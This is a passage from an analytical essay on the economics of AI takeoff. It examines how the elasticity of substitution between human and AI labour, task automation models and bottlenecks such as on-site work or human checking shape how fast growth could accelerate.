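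The ceiling on human and AI labour assumes that only people can do the work counted in H, so AI labour, M, never adds to it. If σ is below 1, the incentive to use AI for that work grows quickly. The price of human labour relative to AI labour is (M/H)^(1/σ), which rises 3.8-fold every year at σ = 0.5. Suppose AI systems can do the human part of the work, but so badly that replacing one person takes a thousand units of AI labour. If the two kinds of labour start at the same price, using AI for the human part becomes cheaper after 5.2 years. From then on, AI labour enters both terms of the formula, no scarce input remains, and growth rises towards the AI rate.

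Trammell and Korinek model firms that can use capital either as equipment for workers or as robots that do the workers' jobs. Robots become worth building once equipment per worker exceeds α/(1 − α) times the price of a robot, where α is equipment's share of income. If that share is a third, the threshold is half the price of a robot. Machines only complement workers until that point, after which additional machines are perfect substitutes for them. They infer that as long as machines that can do all work are possible at some cost, rising wages will eventually make them profitable, even if robots never improve.

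Christiano reached a similar view in an earlier essay, *three impacts of machine intelligence*. He describes a period when people and automation are complements, followed by one when they are substitutes. He compares this to horses, which complemented carriages until engines replaced them.

AI may be unable to replace some human work because the customer is paying for a person. Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, sport, religious services and the oversight of AI. If such work were essential to everything else the economy produces, the ceiling would be permanent. Of the four, only oversight could plausibly be essential in this way. People buy the others for their own sake, so a shortage of them would not stop other production.

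### Does modest complementarity slow takeoff?

Replying to *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, Christiano gives complementarity as the first reason to expect a slower takeoff than the simple sum implies. He calls today's complementarity "massive" and writes that "even modest amounts of complementarity significantly slow down takeoff". He sees perhaps a 30 percent chance that one source of complementarity, horizon length, is enough on its own to make takeoff unambiguously slow.

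Horizon length is the length of the tasks that an AI system can complete reliably. A system that can work alone for an hour but not for a month needs people to divide a month-long project into pieces and combine the results. People and AI then have different strengths, and σ is finite.

Whether modest complementarity matters much depends on what counts as modest. Compared with perfect substitutes, the transition is 11 percent longer at an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 10, 25 percent longer at σ = 5, and 50 percent longer at σ = 3. Few people would call the first two increases significant. Christiano has a better case when the question is whether the test classes a takeoff as fast or slow, because he puts most of his probability of a fast takeoff close to the dividing line, where a slightly longer transition can change the result. For example, if AI labour grows fourfold a year, the takeoff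 is fast with perfect substitutes and slow at σ = 3.

The 30 percent is a guess, and Christiano doesn't give a corresponding value of σ. Under the formula, takeoff counts as slow only if σ is below about 2.6 when AI labour grows fivefold a year, or below about 1.6 when it grows tenfold. Horizon length also fits poorly with a constant σ, since it increases as AI improves. If σ were 2 up to the midpoint and infinite afterwards, the transition would last 9.9 years instead of 13.2. This would hardly affect the test, because the growth that decides it comes before the midpoint.

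A more serious problem with the argument is that it holds the growth of AI labour fixed, while the growth rates people quote are often for revenue or spending. Revenue grows as fast as AI labour if humans and AIs are perfect substitutes, but more slowly if they are imperfect substitutes, because the price of AI labour falls. If AI revenue triples every year while AI is still a small part of the economy, then at σ = 2 AI labour must be growing nearly ninefold each year.

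Complementarity then has the opposite effect on Christiano's test. With revenue tripling, output rises by 119 percent in the four years before the first one-year doubling if people and AI are perfect substitutes, but by only 77 percent at σ = 2, so the takeoff changes from slow to fast. The transition takes equally long in both cases, because tripling revenue fixes how quickly AI's share rises. But the growth rate at each point in the transition differs, and is higher when AI labour grows faster.

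So Christiano's claim holds for forecasts based on the quantity of AI labour, for instance on chips and software efficiency, but not for forecasts that extrapolate revenue. Christiano extrapolates revenue elsewhere in the same reply, guessing that it grows two- to fourfold a year. US spending on AI computing grew 2.4-fold in 2025, which is low enough that the takeoff would be slow both at σ = 2 and with perfect substitutes.

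### The reply from Amdahl's law

A commenter in the same discussion replied that complementarity is low enough to ignore because Amdahl's law suppresses it, but that a slow takeoff would be likely if this were wrong. The commenter didn't explain how the law suppresses complementarity.

Amdahl's law comes from a 1967 paper on parallel computing. If a fraction f of the work cannot go any faster, speeding up the rest without limit makes the whole at most 1/f times as fast. *AI's most important number has never been measured* applies the law to professional work, where the total speedup is at most fourfold if a quarter of the job stays as slow as before. A CES function with σ = 0.5 and human share f has the same ceiling, so the law, taken at face value, is an argument for strong complementarity.

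The commenter was presumably thinking of the incentive to automate the remaining human work. Suppose a project would take people 100 hours. AI does 90 hours' worth of the work a hundred times as fast, in 0.9 hours, and people do the other 10 hours' worth. The project then takes 10.9 hours, and making the AI ten times faster would save less than an hour. Giving the remaining human work to an AI only five times as fast as a person would cut the total to 2.9 hours. The faster AI gets, the more a firm gains by replacing the slower humans. Christiano partly agrees, because he thinks the large advantages of full automation provide plausible arguments for low complementarity.

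*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models work as a sequence of steps. A firm can hand several consecutive steps to AI and have a person check only the last. This saves human time, but the AI must get every step right. If checking takes t minutes and each step succeeds with probability q, a chain of n steps takes t/q^n minutes of human time on average.

Suppose a check takes 10 minutes however long the chain is. With 90 percent reliability, three steps take 33 minutes of human time if a person checks each one, and 14 minutes if a person checks only the whole chain. With 50 percent reliability, the chain takes longer, at 80 minutes compared with 60. The best chain length is about 10 steps at 90 percent reliability and about 100 steps at 99 percent. At these lengths, the increase in reliability cuts human time per step from about 3 minutes to about 16 seconds.

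In the setting of *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, human time per step therefore falls roughly in proportion to the AI's error rate. If AI labour doubles every year and the error rate halves, total demand for human checking stays constant and people never become the bottleneck. If the error rate falls by only 30 percent a year, demand for checking grows by 40 percent a year, far faster than the number of people. Christiano's horizon length and the commenter's removal of humans thus both depend on how reliably AI can complete a long chain of steps.

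Liang (2026) gives a reason to doubt that people disappear from the process so smoothly. In Liang's model, a task consists of many small decisions, and some fraction of them is novel, meaning the AI's prior knowledge doesn't cover them and a person must decide. As long as that fraction is above zero, human effort grows in proportion to the size of the task. Better AI reduces the effort needed per unit of work, but total effort still grows in proportion to the task. Human effort stops growing with the task only when no decisions are novel, and there is no intermediate case. Liang assumes this division between novel and routine decisions and does not measure it, so the model can't be used to determine how much novelty real work contains.

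The commenter needs σ to be large for complementarity to be negligible throughout, but neither mechanism makes it large. In both, people are essential to a process until the firm can do without them, so the process would run close to the human pace for a long time and speed up abruptly when the last person leaves. Even if each such change is fast, as the commenter claims, the economy as a whole could change slowly, because a law firm, a hospital and a building site would not lose their last human step in the same year. If those dates were spread over two decades, the economy's transition would also take about two decades.

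## Interchangeable within a task, complementary between tasks

The CES function treats people and AI as separate inputs that do different work. Economists who study automation usually prefer a task model, which goes back to a 1998 paper by Joseph Zeira. In this model, output requires many tasks, and a firm uses either a person or a machine for each one, whichever is cheaper. People and machines are therefore perfect substitutes within a task. Economists usually set the elasticity of substitution σ between tasks below 1, because extra work on one task cannot make up for neglecting another.

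Building a house, for example, takes both plans and bricklaying. Software that draws plans for almost nothing replaces architects. It also makes houses cheaper, so people order more of them and bricklayers earn more, at least until former architects start competing for bricklaying work. AI substitutes for the architect and complements the bricklayer, until a robot can lay bricks for less than the bricklayer's wage.

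### A ceiling that rises with automation

Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks and 100 workers, one on each. At σ = 0.5, output is the harmonic mean of the amounts of each task, which is 1 divided by the average of their reciprocals. With one unit of every task, output is 1.

If machines do 50 of the tasks in unlimited amounts, one divided by the amount of each of those tasks is practically zero, so the average falls from 1 to 0.5 and output doubles. That assumes the 50 displaced workers stay idle. If they move to the remaining tasks, two people work on each, the average falls to 0.25 and output quadruples. If machines do 90 of the tasks, output rises 10-fold when displaced workers stay idle and 100-fold when they move.

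For any fraction f of tasks with an unlimited supply of machines, the ceilings relative to the starting level are

idle: (1 − f)^(σ/(σ − 1))

moved: (1 − f)^(1/(σ − 1))

The first is the ceiling from the two-input CES function, with f in place of AI's initial share. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) derives the second as the limit that wages approach when machines become abundant. Machines then earn almost nothing, so wages account for all of output.

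| σ between tasks | f = 50%, idle | f = 50%, moved | f = 90%, idle | f = 90%, moved | f = 99%, moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 18 | 316 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 32 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 billion |

At σ = 0.5, automating the first 90 percent of tasks raises the ceiling 100-fold, and automating the next 9 percent raises it another 100-fold.

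If the ceiling on output is high, output can grow rapidly for several years before nearing it. Suppose machines can do 90 percent of tasks, σ is 0.5 and the number of workers is constant. AI labour starts at nine times human labour and doubles every year. Output then grows by 82 percent in the first year, 53 percent in the third and 12 percent in the sixth. Observers in the second year might think the transition had arrived, but growth would fade unless machines took over more tasks.

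### Baumol's cost disease and the last tasks

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, often shrink as a share of GDP, while industries that improve slowly, including many services, take up more of it. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, build it into a task model with σ below 1. Their machines are capital in general, but the same formula holds for AI labour M and human labour H:

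AI's share ÷ human share = (f/(1 − f))^(1/σ) × (M/H)^ρ

AI's share of labour's contribution to output rises as machines take over more tasks but, as in the two-input model with σ below 1, falls as AI labour becomes more abundant. Suppose AI labour is 1,000 times human labour and σ is 0.5. If machines can do 90 percent of tasks, AI's share is 7.5 percent. It passes 10 percent when machines can do 91 percent of tasks, 50 percent at 97 percent, and 90 percent at 99 percent. The transition, from onset to the 90 percent mark, therefore happens while machines take over the last tenth of tasks.

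In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Growth settles at a steady rate, and capital's share of income levels off at about a third. Workers earn the other two-thirds even though the tasks left to them dwindle towards zero, because those tasks are essential and expensive.

The ceiling determines the growth rate. If the fraction of tasks left to people shrinks at rate a, the ceiling rises at a/(1 − σ) plus the growth rate of human labour. At σ = 0.5 with a constant workforce, automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year yields growth of 2 percent a year. Korinek and Suh use these values in their business-as-usual scenario, where output grows roughly as fast as it has in rich countries over the past century.

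In the long run, output grows as fast as the ceiling or AI labour, whichever grows more slowly. The table assumes that σ = 0.5, AI labour doubles every year, human labour grows by 3 percent a year including productivity gains, and machines already do most tasks.

| Tasks left to people halve every | Ceiling grows each year by | Long-run growth | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 312% | 100% | rises from 10 to 90% in 6 years |
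| 18 months | 160% | 100% | rises from 10 to 90% in 17 years |
| 2 years | 106% | 100% | rises from 10 to 90% in 150 years |
| 3 years | 64% | 64% | falls |
| 10 years | 18% | 18% | falls |
| 70 years | 5% | 5% | falls |

The last row is close to the historical pace of 1 percent a year. For AI labour to set the growth rate, the tasks left to people would have to halve about every two years, which is about 35 times the historical pace. In the bottom three rows, faster growth of AI labour would not change long-run growth. Forecasters therefore cannot date the transition from the growth of AI labour alone, because they also need to know how fast machines will take over the last tasks.

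The table also shows that AI's share is a poor guide to growth when tasks are complements. If the tasks left to people halve every three years, the economy grows by 64 percent a year while AI's share falls. Under a definition based on shares, this is not a transition, although growth is about 20 times faster than before. In another simulation, Aghion and colleagues add general technical progress of 2 percent a year and choose a path of automation that holds capital's share constant for 150 years, and growth accelerates throughout.

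These results depend on the assumed pace of automation. Aghion and colleagues consider making that pace depend on research effort, but conclude that economists don't yet know enough to choose the right assumptions. They conclude more firmly that when σ is below 1, explosive growth requires machines to do every task, because otherwise scarce human labour eventually limits growth. Once machines do everything, output is proportional to the stock of machines, and the growth rate rises as technology improves.

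### When labour stops being scarce

The ceiling applies when machines are abundant. If automation runs ahead of the supply of machines, human labour can stop being scarce before machines are able to do every task. Korinek and Suh spread the available machines evenly over the tasks that machines can do, and people over the rest. Each automated task then gets M/f units of machine labour and each human task gets H/(1 − f) units of human labour. A worker is worth more than a machine only while the first number is larger. The two are equal when

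f = M/(M + H)

Beyond this threshold, so few tasks require people that firms move some workers back to tasks machines can also do. One more worker then adds the same output as one more machine, and total output is M + H, as in the model with perfect substitutes. The threshold does not depend on σ, so this happens however strongly the tasks complement each other.

The threshold is 50 percent of tasks when there are equal amounts of machine and human labour, and 91 percent when there is ten times as much machine labour as human labour. In Korinek and Suh's illustration of the second case, with σ at 0.2, wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks, and soon afterwards fall by about 85 percent. High wages at 80 percent automation therefore don't show that human labour will stay scarce.

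Korinek and Suh simulate three paths besides business as usual, all with σ at 0.5. In the first two, machines can eventually do every task, after 20 years in one and five in the other. Wages collapse before full automation, after about three years in the faster case, and growth settles at 18 percent a year. In the third, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks that machines can't yet do. Wages collapse at first, but by about year nine the economy has built enough machines that labour is scarce again, and wages recover.

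Growth can thus take off before machines can do the last task, but the gap shrinks as the number of machines grows. The simulations start with 4.6 units of capital per unit of labour, which puts the initial threshold at 82 percent. If AI labour were 1,000 times human labour, the threshold would be 99.9 percent and the gap would almost vanish. Rapid growth in AI labour therefore keeps people scarce for longer, provided some tasks still need them.

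The 18 percent figure is also a poor guide to how fast AI could make the economy grow. It follows from assuming that a machine produces half its own value each year and loses a tenth of that value to wear, and that households are patient enough to invest 56 percent of output. Machines in these scenarios take over more tasks but do not become more productive at the tasks they already do.

### How task difficulty shapes the curve

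Hanson's 2001 paper includes a version in which falling computer prices determine the pace of automation. It ranks all jobs by people's advantage over computers. Computers do the jobs below a border and people do the rest. The border moves up as computers get cheaper.

In Hanson's example, people's advantage over computers is three times as large at the 75th percentile of jobs as at the 25th. For computers to go from doing 25 percent of job types to 75 percent, their price must therefore fall threefold relative to wages. Workers also crowd into a third as many job types, which lowers wages threefold relative to output per person. Together, these mean that computer prices must fall ninefold relative to output per person. If prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22 percent a year, the shift takes about four years. If people's advantage varied thirtyfold instead of threefold,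 it would take about eight.

Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, a technical note on the website of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, derives a general formula. The cost of automating each task falls at a constant rate λ, and a firm automates a task when a machine becomes cheaper than a worker. If most tasks are of middling difficulty and few are very easy or very hard (a logistic distribution of the logarithm of difficulty), the automated share follows an S-curve. The time it takes to rise from 5 to 95 percent is

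5.9 × ν/λ

where ν measures the spread of difficulty. In other words, the time depends on how many halvings of cost separate the easy tasks from the hard ones. If a task at the 95th percentile costs 1,000 times as much to automate as one at the 5th, ten halvings are needed. That takes ten years if costs halve every year and 30 years if they halve every three. If the hard task costs a million times as much, both times double.

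Nobody has measured this spread well, as Latham-Proença acknowledges, so the note directly assumes a transition of 15 years, with a range of 5 to 30. The reasoning is that AI research and software could change within a few years, while power supply, factories and regulation would take roughly another decade. Elsewhere the note assumes that machine costs halve every three years. At that rate they would fall about 30-fold in 15 years, which would be enough only if the hard tasks cost no more than about 30 times as much to automate as the easy ones. That is a narrow spread for work ranging from bookkeeping to nursing.

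Latham-Proença also estimates how much growth remains if automation stops early. Growth starts at 2 percent and reaches 18 percent, a figure borrowed from Korinek and Suh, if machines take over all the remaining human tasks. It reaches 12.1 percent if they take over three-quarters and 7.7 percent if they take over half. Latham-Proença got these two intermediate figures by drawing a curve between the endpoints, not by solving the task model, and warns that they apply only to the transition, since the tasks left to people would later cause diminishing returns to machines.

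On a logistic curve, the share of tasks left to people eventually shrinks by a constant percentage each year, so the ceiling keeps rising at a steady rate. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) gives a reason to expect that share to shrink more slowly. In their model, a machine needs data specific to each task, and the economy generates those data only by carrying out the task. When tasks are complements and the supply of capital is fixed, machines eventually do almost everything, but the share left to people shrinks only as a power of time. Machines could do the remaining tasks, but so inefficiently that people are cheaper.

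A power law makes a large difference to growth. Suppose the share left to people falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of years since automation began. At σ = 0.5, the ceiling then rises as t², so it grows about 21 percent in year 10 but only 4 percent in year 50. But when Farboodi and colleagues let the economy invest in more capital, output becomes infinite in finite time. Data improve machines on tasks they already do, open up new tasks and never wear out, so reinvestment outweighs the slow automation of the last tasks. Scarce data can therefore delay the takeover of those tasks without preventing explosive growth.

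The need for workers to build AI can also prolong the transition. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) distinguishes workers AI can replace from workers it cannot replace and needs, such as the machine-learning engineers who build it. Firms start to use AI when its productivity passes one threshold. At a second, higher threshold, AI has replaced every replaceable worker in producing final goods. Between the two thresholds, the growing AI sector bids up engineers' wages, so AI must become still more productive to stay competitive.

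The gap between the thresholds depends on c, the share of AI's production cost that goes to these irreplaceable workers. If substitutable workers, engineers and everyone else are equally important in making final goods, Jackson and Kanik's formulas give a second threshold ((1 + c)/(1 − c))^c times the first. At c = 0.5, AI productivity must rise 1.7-fold between the thresholds, which takes about ten months if it doubles every year. At c = 0.9, it must rise 14-fold, which takes almost four years. If only irreplaceable workers can build AI (c = 1), substitution never finishes.

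Training more engineers brings both thresholds forward but does not change their ratio. A monopoly in AI production slows adoption by keeping prices high. In this example, AI accounts for at most a third of spending on final goods, because the other two kinds of worker keep their tasks. Full substitution in Jackson and Kanik's sense therefore still leaves the economy far from running mainly on AI.

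### Jobs that stay human

In Hanson's case where some jobs can only be done by humans, output doubles every 27 months, compared with every 18 months without such jobs. The exponent on human labour in the production function falls from 0.25 to 0.05 rather than to zero, so humans permanently keep a fifth of labour's former role, and wages rise with output.

The effect is this mild because Hanson's production function has an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1, so the human jobs keep a constant share of the economy. If σ were 0.5 and humans still did a fifth of all tasks, output could reach at most 25 times that of an economy without machines, and after that human labour would again set the growth rate.

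In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) calls work a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of that work or the value of an extra unit of it. He calls all other work supplementary. Restrepo suggests energy production, logistics and scientific research as bottlenecks, and the arts, hospitality and customer support as supplementary work.

Restrepo assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and that computing power will grow without limit. Under these assumptions, machines eventually do all bottleneck work. As in Trammell and Korinek's argument about robots, the value of bottleneck work that only people did would rise until it was worth using even very expensive machines to do it. Supplementary work can stay human because its value need not rise in this way.

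Once machines do all the bottleneck work, output is the sum of two parts, one proportional to computing power and the other contributed by people. Output therefore eventually grows at the same rate as computing power, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. This holds even if tasks were strong complements before. Complementarity can delay this stage, but it does not lower the final growth rate.

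The transition can take two forms. If computing power is scarce, firms automate each task only when they have enough of it, and wages change smoothly. If computing power is plentiful and know-how is scarce, firms automate each task as soon as someone finds out how, and wages jump up or down. The growth of computing power is a reasonable guide to timing in the first case, but timing in the second depends on discoveries that are much harder to extrapolate. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations per second, using an estimate from 2023, and a human brain's at 10^16 to 10^18, which makes all the world's computers equivalent to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. AI systems may need more or less computation than a brain does, but these figures suggest that computing power could remain scarce for years.

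*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) challenges the assumption that machines can do every task with a finite amount of computing power. Moravec's paradox is that some things that are easy for people, such as walking over rough ground, are hard for machines. The paper shows that human labour persists if even one essential physical task is impossible to automate with any amount of computing power. If computing power stops growing at some level, human labour can also persist when such a task needs a large but finite amount. The first condition is very demanding, because it requires that no machine could do what a human body does, however much computing power it used. The second is easier to meet, but it matters only if computing power levels off before there is enough to automate the hardest tasks.

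*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes a different last bottleneck, people checking AI's work. It builds on Jones and Tonetti's finding that explosive growth requires removing every weak link, and argues that even 1 percent of essential human oversight would prevent a singularity, in which output becomes infinite in finite time. Even if so, with 1 percent of tasks left to people, output could still rise up to 100-fold at σ = 0 and 10,000-fold at σ = 0.5, provided displaced workers can do the checking. If they cannot, output could not rise at all at σ = 0 and could rise at most 100-fold at σ = 0.5. A task that prevents a singularity may therefore have little effect on when growth speeds up, as long as many people can learn to do it.

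### Research as another set of tasks

Aghion and colleagues apply the same formula, again with σ below 1, to research, which also consists of tasks, some of which machines can do. If machines take over a fixed set of research tasks, human researchers still limit the flow of ideas. In the usual case, where ideas get harder to find, the level of technology rises but its long-run growth rate doesn't. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks every year, researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and technology grows faster even with a constant number of researchers.

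Aghion and colleagues find that output can become infinite in finite time when machines do all the research. Restrepo also assumes that machines do all the research, but finds steady growth. In Restrepo's model, if computing power grows at rate g, output grows at g × (1 + r), where r is the returns to research. This is the number of times technology doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. If r is 1 and computing power doubles every year, technology also doubles every year and output quadruples every year.

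The two results differ because the models make different assumptions about how the supply of machines grows. In Aghion and colleagues' model, the economy invests part of its output in more machines, which do more research, which raises output again. Restrepo fixes the growth rate of computing power in advance. If that rate is a doubling every year, computing power only doubles even when output quadruples.

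## How strong the complementarity is

When human and AI labour are the only two inputs, the elasticity of substitution σ between them largely determines whether a transition happens and how long it takes. If σ is below 1, there is no transition. At 1.5 the transition takes 20 years, and at 3 it takes 10. A task model depends instead on σ between tasks and on how fast machines take over tasks. There appears to be no published estimate of σ between AI and human workers, but economists have measured related quantities, which forecasters often use instead.

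### Capital and labour

Economists have published at least 3,186 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in 121 studies, and the estimates average 0.9. But some results are more likely to be published than others, and correcting for this bias lowers the average to 0.5. It falls to about 0.3 if one also favours sector data over national data, and studies that use firms' demand for capital as well as for labour.

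Oberfield and Raval, in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, use data on individual factories to estimate that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in US manufacturing is about 0.5 to 0.7. The estimate combines two responses to higher wages. Each factory can buy more machines per worker, and customers can switch to factories that already use less labour, whose prices rise less. Oberfield and Raval estimated both responses using the factories that existed in each census year. The data come from the Census of Manufactures for 1987 to 2007 and are described in the *CES Aggregation Online Appendix*.

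If the elasticity between people and AI were this low, more AI labour would soon stop adding to growth. But the estimate may not apply to AI, because most capital consists of buildings, vehicles and tools that people use, whereas AI labour is by definition work that a person would otherwise do. A lathe, for example, is worth little without an operator. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) adds that an economy-wide figure covers too many kinds of capital to be informative about AI, and can differ a lot from the elasticity within a firm or sector.

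How easily capital substitutes for labour seems to depend on the kind of capital. Jerbashian's *On the Elasticity of Substitution between Labor and ICT and IP Capital* (2024) separates information technology and intellectual property from traditional capital, using data on nine European countries from 1996 to 2020. It finds that the two together are gross substitutes for labour, with σ above 1. They are closer to AI than traditional machinery is, but the estimate still mostly reflects computers operated by people.

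### Why a measured elasticity can shift

Even a good estimate depends on whether firms could automate more tasks during the period it covers. In the task model, where f is the fraction of tasks that machines do, firms use machine labour M and human labour H in the ratio

M/H = f/(1 − f) × (wage ÷ machine price)^σ

Suppose σ between tasks is 0.5, machines do half the tasks, and the price of machines halves relative to wages. If f stays at 50 percent, M/H rises 1.41-fold, and an economist who estimates the elasticity of substitution from prices and quantities gets 0.5, the correct figure for substitution between tasks. If cheaper machines also lead firms to automate another tenth of all tasks, f rises to 60 percent, M/H rises 2.12-fold, and the estimate is about 1.1. People and machines then look like gross substitutes instead of gross complements, even though σ between tasks is still 0.5.

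This effect can also fade. In *AI, scale and task-based theories of automation*, Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026) modelled computer vision, where a firm must pay a fixed cost to train a system for each task before it can use the system cheaply. They estimated the costs partly from a fine-tuning experiment and calibrated the model to US data for 2023. In the model, as computing gets cheaper, automation by 2035 reaches 23 percent of firms, which employ 60 percent of workers. The elasticity of substitution between labour and AI starts above 1 and ends below it, so labour's share of income falls and then recovers.

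The formula suggests why this might happen. While many tasks are left to automate, cheaper AI mostly extends automation to new ones. Once few are left within reach, the only remaining effect of cheaper AI is substitution between tasks. An estimate of σ that is correct for 2026 could therefore be badly wrong for 2035.

### What firms that use AI have done

Modellers have had to choose values for σ and test how much the choice matters. Wabenga Yango tries values from 1.5 to 10. Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti (2026), in *Cheaper AI, More Informality?*, note that nobody has a direct estimate for Latin America. They infer a range of 0.8 to 1.6 from an index of occupations' exposure to AI and run their model at 0.8 and 1.5, which lie on opposite sides of 1.

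Spending records come closer to direct evidence. In *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), Ryan Stevens of Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, followed firms that had hired freelancers through online marketplaces such as Upwork before ChatGPT came out. Between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the marketplaces' share of total spending fell from 0.66 to 0.14 percent, while OpenAI and Anthropic's share rose from zero to 2.85 percent. More than half of the firms that had paid for freelancers in the second quarter of 2022 paid for none three years later.

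To get closer to cause and effect, Stevens compared firms that had relied heavily on freelancers with firms that had not. Among the heaviest users, each dollar drop in freelancer spending came with a 3-cent rise in AI spending. In the next group down, the rise was 30 cents. The heaviest users were spending unusually large amounts on freelancers in late 2021, so some of the later drop may have had other causes. The figures also exclude spending on AI from Google and Microsoft and on the engineers who set the systems up.

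These numbers indicate what AI costs compared with the freelancers it replaces. They are not an elasticity, and the study lacks the prices needed to calculate one. Freelance writing and coding are also among the easiest kinds of work to hand over to AI, so even perfect substitution there would be compatible with strong complementarity across the economy.

*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) matches a survey of Danish firms' technology to monthly wage records. It measures how far employment at firms that first used AI in 2023 departed from its earlier trend, relative to firms that had not adopted AI. On this measure, employment at adopters was 6 percent lower after two years and 11 percent lower by late 2025. The whole gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time employees, which hired less but did not lay people off. Hiring fell 25 percent below trend in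 the occupations most exposed to AI and 7 percent below trend in others. Wages did not change, and the employment effect was too small to show up in national figures.

In standard theory, cheaper AI reduces a firm's employment only if σ exceeds the price elasticity of demand for its product, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. Otherwise the firm grows enough to need more people. The Danish result therefore suggests that small firms replace people fairly easily, but calculating σ from it would require data on prices and sales. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) addresses part of this problem with data from 41 countries. Its model splits the effect of adopting AI into a firm-wide productivity gain and changes in the tasks each type of worker does.

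Evidence from software companies suggests that tasks are complements. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, tracked 300 million work events, such as code updates and calendar entries, at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Both coding assistants and more autonomous agents made coding more productive, but only part of the gain reached the firms' software output. When firms used agents, code review was the bottleneck. Reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent a larger share of updates back for revision.

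### Can remote work replace on-site work?

AI may learn to do computer work well before robots can do physical work. How much the economy would then grow depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between work that can be done remotely and work that cannot. In a 2025 essay for the research group Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett argued that this elasticity is high. Barnett used a language model to classify the tasks in a US government database of occupations, and it labelled 34 percent of them as possible to do remotely.

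Barnett's main evidence is the COVID-19 pandemic. About a third of US workers switched to working from home, yet output fell by only about 9 percent between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and much of that fall may have come from people who stopped working altogether. A CES function fitted to the data gives σ = 12.9, which Barnett says to take with "a huge grain of salt". Barnett also uses the elasticity between skilled and unskilled workers as a guide. A review of 682 estimates found that most lie between 1 and 3, and that the true value is nearer 4 after correcting for publication bias. Barnett's pessimistic bound is 0.5, which economists have used for food and other goods.

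The table applies Barnett's formula with remote work at 34 percent of the total, on-site labour constant and displaced workers idle.

| σ between remote and on-site work | Output if remote labour rises 100-fold | Output if it rises 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| 1 | 4.8 times | 10 times |
| 2 | 16 times | 130 times |
| 4 | 26 times | 240 times |
| 10 | 31 times | 300 times |

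In Barnett's scenarios, half of the displaced workers move to on-site jobs, which raises the lowest figure to about a doubling. Barnett thinks tenfold growth is more likely. Whether σ is 4 or 10 makes little difference, so the dispute is about whether σ is above 1 and stays there.

According to one published reply, the pandemic is a poor test because the tasks that moved online were the easiest to move and government stimulus propped up output. Both push the estimate of σ up. The formula is also about replacing one kind of work with another, but in 2020 accountants did the same work from home and did not replace bricklayers. Barnett concedes a version of this point, that output may have held up because many office tasks could always have been done at home. He replies that AI could then take over a larger share of work, so the gain would be large either way. That is right about the size of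 the gain, but a larger share still leads to a ceiling on output if σ is below 1.

The same reply also argues that a high σ for the whole economy can hide a bottleneck. In its example, an accounting firm uses mostly remote work and a bricklaying firm uses mostly on-site work. Customers switch easily between the two firms' products, but neither firm can replace its own on-site work with remote work. When remote work gets slightly cheaper, customers buy more accounting and less bricklaying, so remote work seems to substitute easily for on-site work across the economy. Once customers have switched, the only substitution left would have to happen inside the firms, and the economy-wide σ falls below 1.

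In one numerical version, σ starts at about 10, as in Barnett's optimistic case. The accounting firm gets a quarter of its inputs from on-site work and the bricklaying firm three-quarters, and accounting is 34 percent of output, so on-site work makes up 58 percent of all inputs. Even if all of it moved into accounting, which needs a quarter-unit of on-site work per unit of output, output could rise only 2.3-fold (0.58/0.25), however much remote labour AI supplied. With a constant σ of 10, by contrast, a thousandfold increase in remote labour raises output 300-fold.

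The example shows that we cannot tell from data on small changes what a thousandfold change would do, but it does not prove that the ceiling is low. When the accounting firm needs only 1 percent of on-site work, output still rises about 50-fold. Which case is closer to reality depends on how much on-site work is left in the most remote-friendly industries and how far people would let those industries replace the others. A widely used calibration by the economists Baqaee and Farhi sets the elasticity at 0.9 between the industries that consumers buy from, and at almost zero between the intermediate goods that firms buy from one another. If those figures hold for large changes, on-site work would quickly become a bottleneck, and Barnett's pessimistic case would be closer to the truth than the optimistic one.

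### Land and the Industrial Revolution

Land is a historical example of an essential, scarce input that stopped limiting growth. Before the Industrial Revolution, it grew the food, the animal feed and most of the fuel. In *When Did Growth Begin?* (2025), Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson fitted a growth model to centuries of British data on wages, population, land rents and capital. The model allows the importance of land in production to change.

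Until 1600, wages rose only when the population fell, as one would expect if productivity was constant and people shared a fixed amount of land. Productivity grew between 1600 and 1800, and then growth accelerated. Wages rose more in about 60 years than they had in the previous 200.

The evidence that land mattered less comes largely from rents. Between 1750 and 1800 the population grew by about 45 percent, and capital grew quickly too. In the medieval economy, that many extra people would have cut wages by more than a quarter and made land much more expensive. Instead wages stagnated and rents stayed nearly flat. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson conclude that much of the acceleration in output came from this declining dependence on land. The decline coincided with the spread of steam engines, which ran on coal and so needed very little land for fuel. According to other research, being close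 to a coalfield helped European cities grow, but only after 1750.

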